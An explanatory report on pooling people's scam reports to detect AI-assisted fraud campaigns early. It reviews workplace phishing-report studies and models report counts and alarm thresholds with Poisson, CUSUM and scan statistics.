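# Crowd reporting as an early warning system for AI-enabled fraud campaigns

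## What is crowd reporting of scams, and what does AI change?

Crowd reporting of scams means collecting reports from people who receive suspected scams, and pooling the reports to find campaigns. A campaign is a set of scam attempts that come from the same people and share methods, accounts or infrastructure. Examples of crowd reporting include an employee pressing a "report phishing" button in an email program and someone forwarding a suspicious text to a phone network. A few hundred reports of the same web address within an hour may point to a campaign that no security software has yet recognised.

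Reporting schemes are older than generative AI, the software that writes text and imitates voices on request. It is harder to say whether they still work once scammers have that software, because clumsy, copied wording was much of what made a scam easy to spot and match with others.

### The main kinds of scam

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) is an industry association that gathers reports from its members and the public. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) defines phishing as a crime that uses both social engineering (manipulating people) and technical trickery to steal identity data and account credentials. In the familiar form, an email imitates a bank and links to a fake login page. The same lure can come by text message (smishing) or phone call (vishing). One APWG member, Crane Authentication, detected 40% more smishing and 20% more vishing in the second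 quarter of 2026 than in the first. These figures come from one company and cover all kinds of scams, with or without AI.

Some scams need a conversation with the victim. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security breaches at organisations, calls an attack pretexting when the criminal invents a scenario and builds trust, often by voice, before asking for anything. For example, a caller might pose as the company's IT help desk.

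In another large group of scams, victims send the money themselves, and the criminal steals no password. Investment scams, romance scams and many fake tech-support calls work this way. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded 2025 losses of $8.6 billion to investment scams, $2.1 billion to tech-support scams and $929 million to romance and confidence scams. Banks find these payments hard to stop because the real customer makes them from their usual device.

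### One fake delivery text, from arrival to warning

Suppose a scammer texts several thousand people one morning, asking each to pay a small redelivery fee for a parcel. The text links to a page that collects card details.

A scammer's software sends a text about a parcel to a list of numbers in turn, so some people receive it hours after others, and many don't read it for another hour. Then a recipient who isn't expecting a parcel forwards it to 7726, the number that phone networks in Britain and the United States keep for reporting such texts. The time between the arrival of a scam attempt and the report of it is called the reporting delay. It may be a minute or a day, and many people who recognise a scam delete it without telling anyone.

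A report can also be blocked before it arrives. APWG finds that mail systems sometimes let a phishing message through but then stop users from forwarding it to APWG's reporting address, because they treat the forwarded copy as harmful.

The next step is to pool the reports, which may be scattered across several organizations. One recipient tells the phone network, another a bank, and another the delivery company. Until these organizations exchange data, each has only a few reports of what looks like a small nuisance.

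Whoever holds the pool of reports has to work out which ones belong together, a task called clustering. It relies mostly on signals, which are pieces of shareable data that point to a scam, such as a web address, phone number, email address or bank account. Exact copies are easy to match. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started from 3.8 million phishing emails reported through APWG between June 2025 and June 2026, and removing identical and incomplete ones left 2.9 million. Near-copies are harder to match because a single phishing site may use thousands of customised web addresses, so APWG counts the base that the addresses share. Matching is harder still when scammers reword each text. A system also needs an alarm threshold, the number of matching reports at which it treats them as a campaign. Setting it high to be cautious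 means waiting for more people to report.

Someone must then check whether the text is a scam, since delivery companies also send genuine texts about fees. Triage sorts reports into harmful, harmless and uncertain, so that people need to review only some of them. Checking takes staff time and can also delay warnings. About 5% of the emails that Park and colleagues studied had too little content to show a theme, and many of these contained little more than an instruction to visit a website. The researchers treated them as confirmed phishing because at least four of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security tools at once, had flagged the link. That rule is sound for research, but an early warning system that used it could not issue a warning until four scanners had already flagged the link.

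Once the checker is satisfied, the address can go on a blocklist, a shared list of web addresses, phone numbers or accounts judged harmful, which software then blocks. Phones and browsers are protected only after their software has checked the new list. Takedown, in which the company hosting the site removes it on request, depends on how quickly that company responds. Meanwhile, the scammer can register a new address and carry on. Finally, the delivery company posts a notice to warn others, and banks watch for payments to the account behind the page.

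All this has to happen quickly. The news article *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of UK scam victims paid within 30 minutes, and it lists fake delivery alerts among the scams responsible. Suppose a scammer sends texts evenly over six hours, every victim pays half an hour after receiving one, and a block stops all further payments two hours after the first text. The quarter of victims who were texted in the first hour and a half will have already paid, but the block saves the other three quarters. If the scammer instead sends every text within ten minutes, the same block saves nobody. The value of a warning therefore depends as much on how long the campaign runs as on how fast the first person reports it.

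### What filters, honeypots and people can each see

A filter is software that blocks or flags a message, call, advert or website without waiting for a person to report it. It checks every message on its own channel as it arrives, and can detect that ten thousand near-identical ones came from the same place, but it detects nothing on other channels. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full version of the breach report, gives a median of 48 text-phishing campaigns a year against phones in large organisations, and notes that these were detected only because the employer managed the phones. The same text sent to an employee's own phone would not have appeared in the data.

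Filters that judge a message by its links can also miss scams that use other means of contact or payment. In the emails that Park and colleagues analysed, 73.0% asked the recipient to visit a web address, but 18.2% asked only for something else, such as a phone call, a reply or a cryptocurrency payment. Another 4.1% asked for more than one action, usually a link together with a phone number or messaging contact. Among fake invoices, 59% directed the victim to call or use a messaging service. The researchers also found that phishing emails routinely carry invisible text meant to confuse detection software, so the text a filter processes may be quite different from what the reader sees.

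A honeypot is a decoy phone number, inbox or account set up to attract scams and record them. Nobody has an honest reason to contact it, so almost everything it collects is suspect, and an operator who plays along can learn the whole script, including the bank account that receives the money. Honeypots are good at catching scams sent to numbers or addresses in bulk but bad at catching targeted ones. A decoy with no employer, family or public history gives a scammer nothing to personalise, and a criminal who searches for victims will probably never find it.

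People know context that neither of the others can see, such as whether a parcel is due or whether the finance director really talks like that. They also receive scams on every channel, including ordinary phone calls. But each person sees only one attempt, may misjudge it, and may not bother to report it.

The most useful reports for early warning often come from people who lost nothing. A near miss is a scam attempt that reached its target but caused no loss, and the target can report it within a minute of reading it. Reports of losses come later because the victim has to pay, discover the deception and decide to tell someone. In a romance or investment scam, the discovery alone may take months.

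Near misses are also far more common than losses. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* describes a survey by Consumer Reports and two partner organisations, which found that scams and cyberattacks had targeted nine in ten Americans, while 17% had lost money. Those figures count people, and most people face many attempts, so the gap between attempts and losses must be wider. Phishing simulations, in which an employer sends harmless fakes to its own staff, give a rough idea of how wide. In Verizon's data, the median click rate was 1.4% for email campaigns and about 2% for phone or text campaigns, though the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email. About 98 in every hundred recipients therefore did not click, and any of them who noticed the message could have reported it.

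### What AI changes for the scammer

The most obvious change is in how scam messages are written. A study by two universities and the security company Barracuda, publicised by Columbia Engineering, found that AI now produces over half of spam email. Its lead author said that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. Much spam is not fraud, however, and for emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment, the estimate was about 14% in April 2025. The study also found attackers using AI to produce several versions of one message, which lets them send more messages, and more varied ones, at almost no cost.

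Personalising scam messages used to be expensive because someone had to research each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested automating this research as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Starting with only email addresses, a program searched the web for each one and kept the first five results. One language model summarised these into a short profile of the person, and another chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. Among about 7,700 participants, the click rate was 3.9% for generic phishing emails, 10.0% for the automatically personalised ones, which cost roughly $0.03 each, and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

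The comparison was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic email. Personal detail therefore seems to have helped the attacker a lot, and fluent prose alone only a little. The study took place at one university and measured clicks rather than stolen money. However, the researchers used freely available models with no special tuning, and regard their result as a lower bound.

Scammers also use AI for more than text. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists cloned voices, fake social profiles and forged identity documents among the tools the FBI describes. Voice cloning undermines the context that makes people good at detecting scams, because recognising a relative's voice on the phone used to count as proof. AI's ability to hold a live conversation may matter more in the long run, since a romance or investment scam needs somebody to answer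 the victim for weeks, and a language model can do that for many victims at once. There is still little evidence of how often criminals hand the whole conversation over to AI.

### How much AI there is in real scams

The main 2026 figures on losses to the public come from the FBI, which gave AI its own section in its annual internet crime report for the first time. PPC Land reports that 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints received in 2025 (about 2%) referred to AI. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4%). Of that $893 million, $632 million came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

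These numbers depend on what victims noticed. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI identifies AI cases from keywords and complainants' statements, and says the true number could be higher. Victims who never suspected AI don't mention it, and some who do mention it may be wrong, so the figure is better read as a count of suspected AI use than of actual use.

Verizon, which studies breaches at organisations, worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on records of 793 malicious users Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining initial access to a target. Verizon connects this with its previous year's finding that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in several years, and Verizon's summary puts it at 16% in both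 of the latest editions of its report. Verizon tentatively concludes that AI help is not making phishing more successful against the organisations it studies.

That is reasonable but weaker than it sounds. Phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure its success rate, and the share would have stayed flat if phishing and every other kind of attack had improved together. The report also doesn't cover fraud against individuals, which Verizon acknowledges may have become more successful without being measured. Still, the finding fits the university experiment fairly well. If most criminals use AI to correct their English, and correct English adds few clicks, the amount of AI-written text could double with little effect on results.

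### Why a report rarely shows whether AI was used

The recipient of a fake delivery text has only a sentence or two and a link, and a competent human or a language model can write the same text. After a phone call, the recipient usually has no recording, only the memory of a voice that sounded right.

Investigators have more evidence, including domain registrations, phone numbers and bank accounts. Most of it can help identify the people behind a campaign but doesn't show how they wrote their messages. For the spam estimate, researchers had no way to know whether a person or a language model had written any given email. They tested AI-text detectors on emails from before the launch of ChatGPT, when almost no email text came from a language model, to learn how often the detectors raised a false alarm. This supports an estimate for a large body of email but cannot establish whether a model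 wrote a particular message.

AI companies have the firmest evidence that a scam involved AI because their logs record what users asked for, which is why Anthropic's records are useful to Verizon. But a careful criminal can run an open model on private hardware, as Czybik and colleagues assumed their attacker would, and then no company has a log. Nearly all data about reporting therefore covers scams in general, and when a result is about "AI scams", it is worth checking how AI involvement was determined.

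### Two meanings of "faster than filters"

Supporters of crowd reporting say that people are faster than filters. They may mean that people catch the same scam earlier. For example, reports might put a fake delivery text on a blocklist by 10 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. Testing this requires knowing when reports of a campaign crossed the alarm threshold and when automated systems first flagged it.

Or they may mean that people catch scams that filters miss, such as a call from a cloned voice or an invoice with a phone number and no link. Filters never flag these scams, so there are no detection times to compare, and the test is how many confirmed scams were discovered only because somebody reported them. A reporting scheme could be slow and still be worth having for these scams, or it could be fast and find few of them.

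## What happened when employees were given a report button?

Employers that run phishing simulations can easily measure crowd reporting, because they can log when each email arrives and when somebody reports it. Security vendors had offered report buttons for years, but *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) was the first published test of whether the staff of one large organisation could collectively detect phishing. The experiment lasted 15 months.

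### How the experiment worked

The partner company employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, it picked 14,733 employees at random and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails, in random order and at random times. The emails imitated broad campaigns rather than attacks on one person, with lures such as a prompt to check a password or an attached delivery note. The company had planned a ninth email, a fake message from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff.

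Participants had a new button in Outlook for reporting suspicious emails. Another 6,300 employees outside the experiment also had it, bringing the total to about 21,000 people. When reporting an email, they could tick a box to say they had already opened its link or attachment.

The experiment also tested other measures by splitting participants at random into twelve groups. Two thirds of participants saw a warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious. Half went to a training page if they fell for an email. Half always heard whether their reports were right, while the other half heard back only when they had reported a legitimate email.

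Participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, a report rate (the share of people receiving a scam attempt who report it) of about 9.4%. They clicked on 5.7%. Office workers who use computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails, compared with 10.2% for staff who rarely use a computer, such as team leaders in logistics, and 7.6% for those who mostly use one specialised program, such as shop staff. The shop staff were also the most likely to click. A campaign against the company's branches would therefore have had more victims and prompted fewer reports than one against its offices.

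### How fast the reports came

About 10% of the reports of simulated emails came within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The timing was similar for all eight emails, although the most reported email received three times as many reports as the least reported.

These are percentages of reports, not recipients. At a report rate of 9.4%, roughly one recipient in a hundred reported an email within five minutes, and three or four in a hundred did so within half an hour. A mailing to thousands of people would still produce dozens of early reports.

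The company never sent one email to thousands of people at once, so Lain and colleagues had to estimate how long a workforce takes to notice a mass mailing from the delays in individual reports. If a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, they expected 8 to 25 reports, with one arriving inside five minutes "with high probability". That is reasonable for 25 reports but optimistic for eight. If each report has a one in ten chance of arriving within five minutes, and people act independently, the chance of at least one arriving that early is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

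Employees may influence each other's decisions to report. Colleagues who receive the same email together can ask each other about it, which might make the first report come sooner, or each might assume that somebody else has already reported it. The simulations were sent at random times, which makes it impossible to tell which happens, because two people at neighbouring desks would usually have received the same one weeks or months apart.

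The warnings also complicate these results. They cut clicks by about two thirds, so they changed how people read the emails and may well have prompted reports too. A new campaign that gets past a filter might carry no warning. Lain and colleagues average reporting times over all the groups, so it is unclear how fast people report an email without one.

### How often the reports were right

The average accuracy of reports was 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures appear to include the simulated phishing emails, which made up most of the reports. Accuracy was much lower for real emails. Of the 7,191 that employees reported, 3,531 (49%) were harmless, 2,371 (33%) were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 1,289 (18%) were malicious.

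Accuracy also differed between people. More than 60% of reporters were right at least 80% of the time. Another 22% were always wrong, but most of them had sent only one report. The most active tenth of reporters were only about 5% more accurate than reporters as a whole.

Among participants who did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and saw no training page afterwards, 6% reported the email immediately. Nearly all of them ticked the box saying they had opened the link or attachment. But in 13% of all reports of simulated emails, the reporter ticked the box without having opened either.

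### How much work the reports made

Lain and colleagues argue that reports need not be very accurate, as long as a second check can sort them with little effort. The company used a commercial anti-phishing appliance for this. The company's first filter had to examine all incoming mail without blocking genuine messages, so it was fairly permissive. The appliance handled only reported emails, which let it spend longer on each one, follow the links, and apply stricter settings. IT staff saw its verdicts on a dashboard and could confirm or overturn them.

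Staff reviewed 689 of the 7,191 real emails, about one and a half a day, and overturned the appliance's verdict on 50 of them (7%). That is a small workload for a company where 21,000 people could send reports. The figures are weaker evidence of how well the emails were sorted, because the appliance alone classified the other 6,502, and the emails that staff reviewed may have been harder than the rest.

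### Whether people kept reporting

Reports came in steadily for all 15 months, and Lain and colleagues found no significant "reporting fatigue". The number of reports even rose in August 2020, when the company introduced the last two simulated emails.

However, the test put little burden on employees. Participants received a simulation about every two months, and 90% of the employees who reported anything sent six reports or fewer over the whole period. The result shows that people don't forget about the button or lose interest in it, but not how they would behave if they had a suspicious message to report every day.

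Employees who were told they had correctly reported a phishing email went on to report more than those who were told only about their mistakes. The difference was statistically significant, but Lain and colleagues do not say how large it was. Their comparison is also slightly biased towards this result, because they put anyone who had reported only legitimate emails in the group without positive feedback, and frequent reporters are less likely to have reported only legitimate emails.

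### The 252 real campaigns

In the last five months, the company also counted how many incoming emails resembled a reported one, within a 20-day window around the date of the report. Employees made 918 reports of real phishing during those months. Lain and colleagues used these matches to link the reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, and also found 1,534 emails with malware attached. On average, each campaign had about 114 emails and fewer than four reports.

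The company's first filter must have let through at least one copy from each of these campaigns, because employees can report only what reaches their inboxes. The 28,830 emails were incoming emails that resembled the reported ones, and Lain and colleagues don't say how many of them the filter delivered. It may have blocked a large share, possibly before anyone pressed the button.

The researchers also did not time the detection of any real campaign. They infer from the delays they measured in simulations that crowd reporting "would have detected" these campaigns soon after they began. A window around the date of a report also includes emails that arrived before the report, for which a warning would have come too late. The 252 campaigns are therefore good evidence that employees notice real phishing that a filter has at least partly missed, but weak evidence that employees notice it first.

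Lain and colleagues expect similar results at other large companies with a varied workforce, but are unsure about very small organisations or those full of IT specialists.

### What a bank's employees reported

*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) covers 50,000 emails that a bank's employees reported between January 2022 and April 2023. The bank had about 60,000 employees, who could report an email by pressing a button or forwarding it to a special address. An outside company judged each report and told the employee the result. If the email was malicious, the team that ran the bank's filters was also told.

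Simulations made up 23.4% of the reported emails. Of the rest, about 45% were harmless and 34% were malicious, nearly double the 18% malicious share in the ETH Zurich experiment. Another 17% were classed as "do not engage" because they posed no direct threat but their motive looked dubious. The bank's staff also reported more, at roughly 0.64 real emails per employee over about 15 months, compared with 0.34 at the Swiss researchers' partner company.

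The study supports the finding that people keep reporting, with around 500 different employees sending reports each week. It can't confirm how quickly they report, because Doing and colleagues had the time of each report but list no delivery times in their data. They say only that 95% of reports came within a day.

In December 2022, employees at the bank received a genuine email saying that their passwords had expired and that they had 60 minutes to change them. Enough people reported it to cause a visible peak in reports of harmless emails. An early warning system that only counted matching reports would have mistaken the email for a fraud campaign and might have blocked it.

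Employees had sensible reasons to suspect the harmless emails they reported. Time pressure, a warning sign that the bank taught its staff, appeared in 80% of them and in 72% of the malicious emails they reported. Reports of harmless emails seemed to rise during and after a large wave of simulations in November 2022, while reports of malicious ones did not. Greater alertness may therefore have produced more false alarms without finding more attacks, although the bank could not control how many attacks reached it.

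The 2.5% of reports that needed further investigation are poor evidence that people outperform software. Doing and colleagues also treat these reports as possible threats that people found and automatic tools missed, but by their own definition, most were in that class because the reporter had left out something essential, such as the email's text or title.

### What later workplace studies add

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) provides the best later test of reporting speed. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company each received one of 19 simulated phishing emails. The report rate was 9.6%, almost the same as in the ETH Zurich experiment, and training made no significant difference to it. The median reporting delay was 21 minutes, whereas most reports in the earlier experiment took over half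 an hour. It took 18.8 hours for 90% of the reports to arrive.

Rozema and Davis also checked whether each design was reported before anyone clicked on it. Of the 17 designs that were both reported and clicked, nine (52.9%) were reported first, typically by about 30 minutes. A share near half is unsurprising when about as many people report an email as click on it (10.4% clicked). Half an hour is little time to check a report and block a link, and Rozema and Davis conclude that the response would have to be automatic.

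Comparing reports with the first click is a harsh test, though, because a later report can still protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the email. Security software that opens links automatically can also be recorded as a click, which could make the first click look earlier than it was. The result is evidence against reports stopping a campaign before anyone falls for it, but it doesn't change the finding that the first reports come quickly.

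Report rates are not always near 10%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a large research university and found a rate of 5.6%, though its data are older than the Swiss data. *From Victims to Defenders* cites an earlier workplace test in which 7% of employees reported the phishing email. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* gives a higher rate of 10.5% across a very large number of employees, but Fortra sells security training and has an interest in the subject.

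| Source | Who received the emails | Period | Report rate | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university employees | 2016–2020 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 employees of a large company | 2019–2020 | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees of a financial technology company | 2024–2025 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Fortra | Employees at many organisations | Published 2025 | 10.5% | 5.4% |

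The differences in click rates partly reflect how convincing the emails were, and two thirds of the people in the ETH Zurich experiment had a warning to help them. A low report rate doesn't mean that everyone else was fooled, because many people never look at the phishing email. In the university campaigns that tracked opens, recipients opened only about 35% of the emails.

A small group of people seems to do much of the reporting. At the university, employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next one 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for those who had not. *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, by Burda, Allodi and colleagues, found a similar pattern in real mail. It examined 8,369 emails that 1,460 employees of a European technical university had forwarded to its security staff between 2019 and 2021. Half of these employees sent only one or two reports each, so together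 they sent at most about 17% of the total. An early warning may therefore depend on whether a campaign reaches one of the habitual reporters, which is almost certain if it goes to the whole staff but not if it goes to a dozen people.

### Reports of AI-written emails at work

None of these studies compares reports of AI-written emails with reports of human-written ones. Human experts wrote the simulated emails in the ETH Zurich experiment, which ended two years before the launch of ChatGPT. The mix of phishing that employees see may have changed a great deal since. According to Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, AI-generated emails stayed between 1% and 4% of reported threats, then jumped to 56% in December 2025 and fell to 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, and any count of AI-written email is uncertain, so its exact percentages may be wrong. If they are roughly right,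 employees still report AI-written phishing in large numbers. But the percentages leave out emails that nobody reported, so they can't show whether employees still report as large a share of the phishing they receive.

The closest evidence is how employees at the financial technology company handled the more convincing emails. Rozema and Davis rated an email as hard to spot if it had few visible errors and closely fitted the recipient's work, both of which AI can now achieve with little effort. Employees clicked on 15.0% of the hard emails and 7.0% of the easy ones. When about twice as many people click, the first victim is likely to come sooner, which leaves less time for someone to report the email first.

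## How many reports does it take to reveal a campaign, and how soon do they come?

How quickly reports expose a campaign depends mostly on how many people it reaches, what share of them report it and how long they take to do so. A short formula combines these three factors, and the workplace experiments provide figures for it.

### A model of the first reports

Suppose a scammer sends the same message to N people at once. A share r of them will eventually report it, and F(t) is the share of those reports that have arrived by time t. The expected number of reports by then, usually written λ (lambda), is:

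λ = N × r × F(t)

If a campaign reaches 1,000 people, 10% of them report it, and a fifth of those reports arrive within 15 minutes, the expected number of reports by then (λ) is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20.

The actual number will vary around this average by chance. If people decide independently, and each is unlikely to report within the period, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events) describes that variation well. It gives the chance of reaching an alarm threshold of k reports:

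P(at least k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Everything after the minus sign is the chance of getting fewer than k reports. For a threshold of one report, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−λ).

For the campaign that Lain and colleagues imagined, with 100 targets and 8 to 25 reports, the expected number of reports after five minutes (λ) is between 0.8 and 2.5. The chance of at least one report by then is 55% to 92%, slightly lower than if the final number of reports were fixed in advance. A system that waits for three reports has a 53% to 99% chance of receiving them within half an hour, by which time about 35% of all reports have arrived.

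### How much the report rate varies

Those ranges are wide because the report rate varies, partly with the message. The most reported simulated email in the ETH Zurich experiment drew 2,538 reports from 14,733 recipients (17%), and the least reported drew 832 (5.6%). If each email went to 100 people at once, the chance of three reports within half an hour would be 94% for the first and 32% for the second.

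The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) describes a test by the security company F-Secure on 82,402 people at four organisations. Staff reported 47% of the emails at an organisation where everybody had a report button, and 13% at one where nobody did. These organisations may have differed in other ways, but a third was still introducing the button, and its staff reported 44% of the emails with it and 11% without it. For a campaign against ten people, a rise from 13% to 47% would increase the expected number of reports from 1.3 to 4.7.

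Recent training may also matter. According to the security company DomainTools, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found a report rate of about 21% among employees trained in the past 30 days, compared with 5% among other employees. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training in their trial, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between companies that train their staff often and those that don't.

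N can also overstate a campaign's audience, because not everyone on a mailing list reads the message. *What You See is Not What You Get*, a 2023 study of email presentation, followed a simulated campaign sent to 12,639 addresses at one organisation and counted only two to three thousand users who opened it in just over two days. Many addresses belonged to part-time or former staff, although the count also missed some readers because the web mail service blocked images by default. Applying a report rate measured on active employees to a list like that would overstate the number of reports.

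Real campaigns give more reason for caution. The 252 that Lain and colleagues found drew an average of at most 3.6 reports each. If such a campaign arrived all at once and people reported it as quickly as they reported the simulations, λ would be about 1.3 after half an hour, and the chance of three reports by then would be only 14%. Even this estimate is high, because the 252 could not include campaigns that nobody reported.

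Verizon's *2018 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2018) is even less encouraging. Across many organisations, employees reported only 17% of 9,697 simulated campaigns. A campaign with a 17% chance of getting any report would get about 0.19 reports on average. Reporting was probably not this low at every workplace. More likely, many had no good way to report an email, or had staff who didn't use it, and no alarm threshold can make up for that.

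### Large, small and slow campaigns

At the ETH Zurich average reporting rate of 9.4%, a message sent to 100,000 people at once would produce about 940 reports in five minutes and 3,290 in half an hour. If only one recipient in a thousand ever reported it, the first five minutes would still produce ten reports on average, with a better than 99% chance of at least three. For a campaign of this size, reports arrive quickly, and most of the delay comes from matching and checking them.

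A campaign with only ten targets produces an expected 0.94 reports in total, so there is a 39% chance that nobody ever reports the message. The chance of at least one report within half an hour is 28%, and the chance of at least three is below 1%. Even with no time limit, only about 7% of such campaigns receive three or more reports.

The table gives the number of people a campaign must reach at once to have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. It assumes the same 9.4% report rate and ETH Zurich timings.

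| Alarm threshold | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 245 people | 70 people | 25 people |
| 3 reports | 570 people | 160 people | 57 people |
| 10 reports | 1,500 people | 430 people | 150 people |

A personalised campaign against a dozen people is smaller than every figure in the table, even those for a single report. Pooling reports across organisations helps if the scammer targets small groups at many organisations. Ten messages to each of 50 companies make a campaign of 500, which should yield about 47 reports. But somebody has to recognise that those reports belong together, and pooling doesn't help if the scammer writes to only ten people in total.

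The model also depends on the targets being a random sample of staff. Hydari and colleagues found that habitual reporters were about ten times as likely as others to report the next email, but the assumption still holds if the scammer picks targets at random. It fails when the targets all come from one team. At the report rates of the ETH Zurich participants, 100 office workers would have a 98% chance of producing three reports in half an hour, while 100 shop staff would have only about a 50% chance.

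Scammers can also send messages slowly. If 100 messages go out evenly over five days, the 9.4 expected reports arrive about 13 hours apart on average, and the chance that any three fall within the same half hour is less than 1%. If the system counts reports over a whole day instead, the chance that at least one of the five days brings at least three reports is roughly 80%.

A slow campaign also gives defenders more time. When reporting delays are short compared with the length of the campaign, the third report comes, on average, after the scammer has sent about 32 messages (3 ÷ 0.094). Defenders can still protect the other 68 people, even though the alarm took a day and a half.

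### Setting the threshold against background noise

Counting over a longer period also picks up more unrelated reports. Employees at the ETH Zurich researchers' partner company reported 7,191 real emails in 15 months, or about 22 per eight-hour working day and 1.4 per half hour. A system that sounded an alarm at any three reports in half an hour, regardless of the emails' content, would produce two or three false alarms a day.

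Clustering removes most of this noise. Suppose the same reports divide evenly into 50 kinds, such as fake invoices and fake parcel notices, and the system counts each kind separately. Three reports of one kind would arrive in the same half hour by chance about once every 18 months.

The threshold should therefore depend on how common each kind of report normally is. An operator decides how many false alarms to tolerate, then uses the Poisson formula to find the lowest count that ordinary reports would rarely reach. With a limit of about one false alarm every three weeks, a service that runs day and night needs a threshold of eight for parcel scams if people normally report two every half hour, but only two for a kind of scam that normally draws one report every ten hours. At the ETH Zurich rates, a parcel scam would have to reach about 180 people at once to raise the expected count to its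 threshold, while the rarer scam would have to reach about 60.

These limits apply to one kind of report at a time. A service that watched 200 kinds would get about ten false alarms a day, so it would need higher thresholds or an easy way to dismiss the false ones.

Ordinary reports are also less regular than the Poisson formula assumes. One genuine password notice caused a burst of reports at the bank that Doing and colleagues studied. A threshold that assumes reports are independent will be too low when a single company-wide email can prompt dozens. A safer method is to set the threshold above nearly all past counts for the same time of the week, such as Monday morning, leaving out known campaigns.

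A system may not need to wait for several reports if it can check each one with little effort. The partner company's anti-phishing appliance examined every reported email, so one report was enough to start an investigation. Requiring several reports matters more for scams that software can't examine, such as phone calls, and for automatic blocks that could do damage if the report is wrong.

### Detecting a small but lasting rise

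A threshold applied separately to each half hour or day doesn't account for earlier reports. If reports of fake invoices rise from two a day to four and stay there, no single day may look alarming. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, deals with this by keeping a running total.

Each day, the system adds the number of new reports to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, set between the normal daily rate and the higher rate it is meant to detect. The total never goes below zero, so a quiet month can't offset later reports and hide a campaign. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

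With a normal rate of two reports a day, the allowance might be three and the limit five. If the next four days bring 4, 5, 3 and 6 reports, the running total of reports above the allowance goes to 1, 3, 3 and then 6, which passes the limit and sets off the alarm on the fourth day. A simple threshold of seven reports in a day would not have set off an alarm on any of those days.

Under the Poisson model, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 190 days and takes about five days on average to detect a rise from two reports a day to four. The plain threshold of seven gives a false alarm about once in 220 days but takes nine days to detect the same rise. Both detect a sudden burst of ten reports equally fast. CUSUM is therefore most useful against scammers who spread their messages out, if the system can still match reports from the fifth day with those from the first.

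Epidemiologists use another method, the scan statistic, when they don't know in advance how long an outbreak will last or whom it will affect. It searches many combinations of place and period for the excess of cases least likely to be due to chance. Martin Kulldorff developed it into a widely used tool in the 1990s. For scam reports, "place" could be a town, a department or the customers of one bank.

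One common score for each combination compares c, the number of reports observed, with e, the number normally expected:

score = c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

Six reports from one department in two hours, where 0.5 would be normal, score 9.4. Twenty reports from the whole company in a day, where 14 would be normal, score only 1.1. Both cases have about six more reports than normal, but the first scores higher because it is much less likely to happen by chance.

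A search through thousands of combinations will always find something odd, so the method has to allow for the size of the search. A computer generates, for example, 999 sets of made-up reports with no campaign in them, repeats the whole search on each, and records the highest score. If the real data's top score is among the ten highest of the 1,000, chance alone would produce one that high about 1% of the time. The method is useful for detecting a campaign against one department or one bank's customers. It adds little when the scammer picks victims at random across a country, because the victims' reports aren't concentrated in any one place or group.

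### Clicks against reports

An alarm is useful only if it comes before most of the harm. In Verizon's 2018 data, the first click in most campaigns came after 16 minutes, and the first report normally came after about 28. Half of the reports had arrived by 33 minutes, and most people who would click had done so in just over an hour. Four years earlier, Verizon had put the first click at 1 minute 22 seconds, so these timings vary a great deal with the emails and people tested.

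Clicks also outnumbered reports at the start of F-Secure's test. According to Connor, more than three times as many people fell for the email as reported it in the first five minutes. The gap then narrowed, and Connor expects more reports than clicks after 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *People working in IT related roles equally susceptible to phishing attempts* puts the three-to-one lead in the first minute of the same study, with the numbers levelling out at around five minutes. In both accounts, the fastest victims act before the fastest reporters, which makes sense because clicking takes less thought. Rozema and Davis found a more even split, with about half of their email designs reported before anyone clicked.

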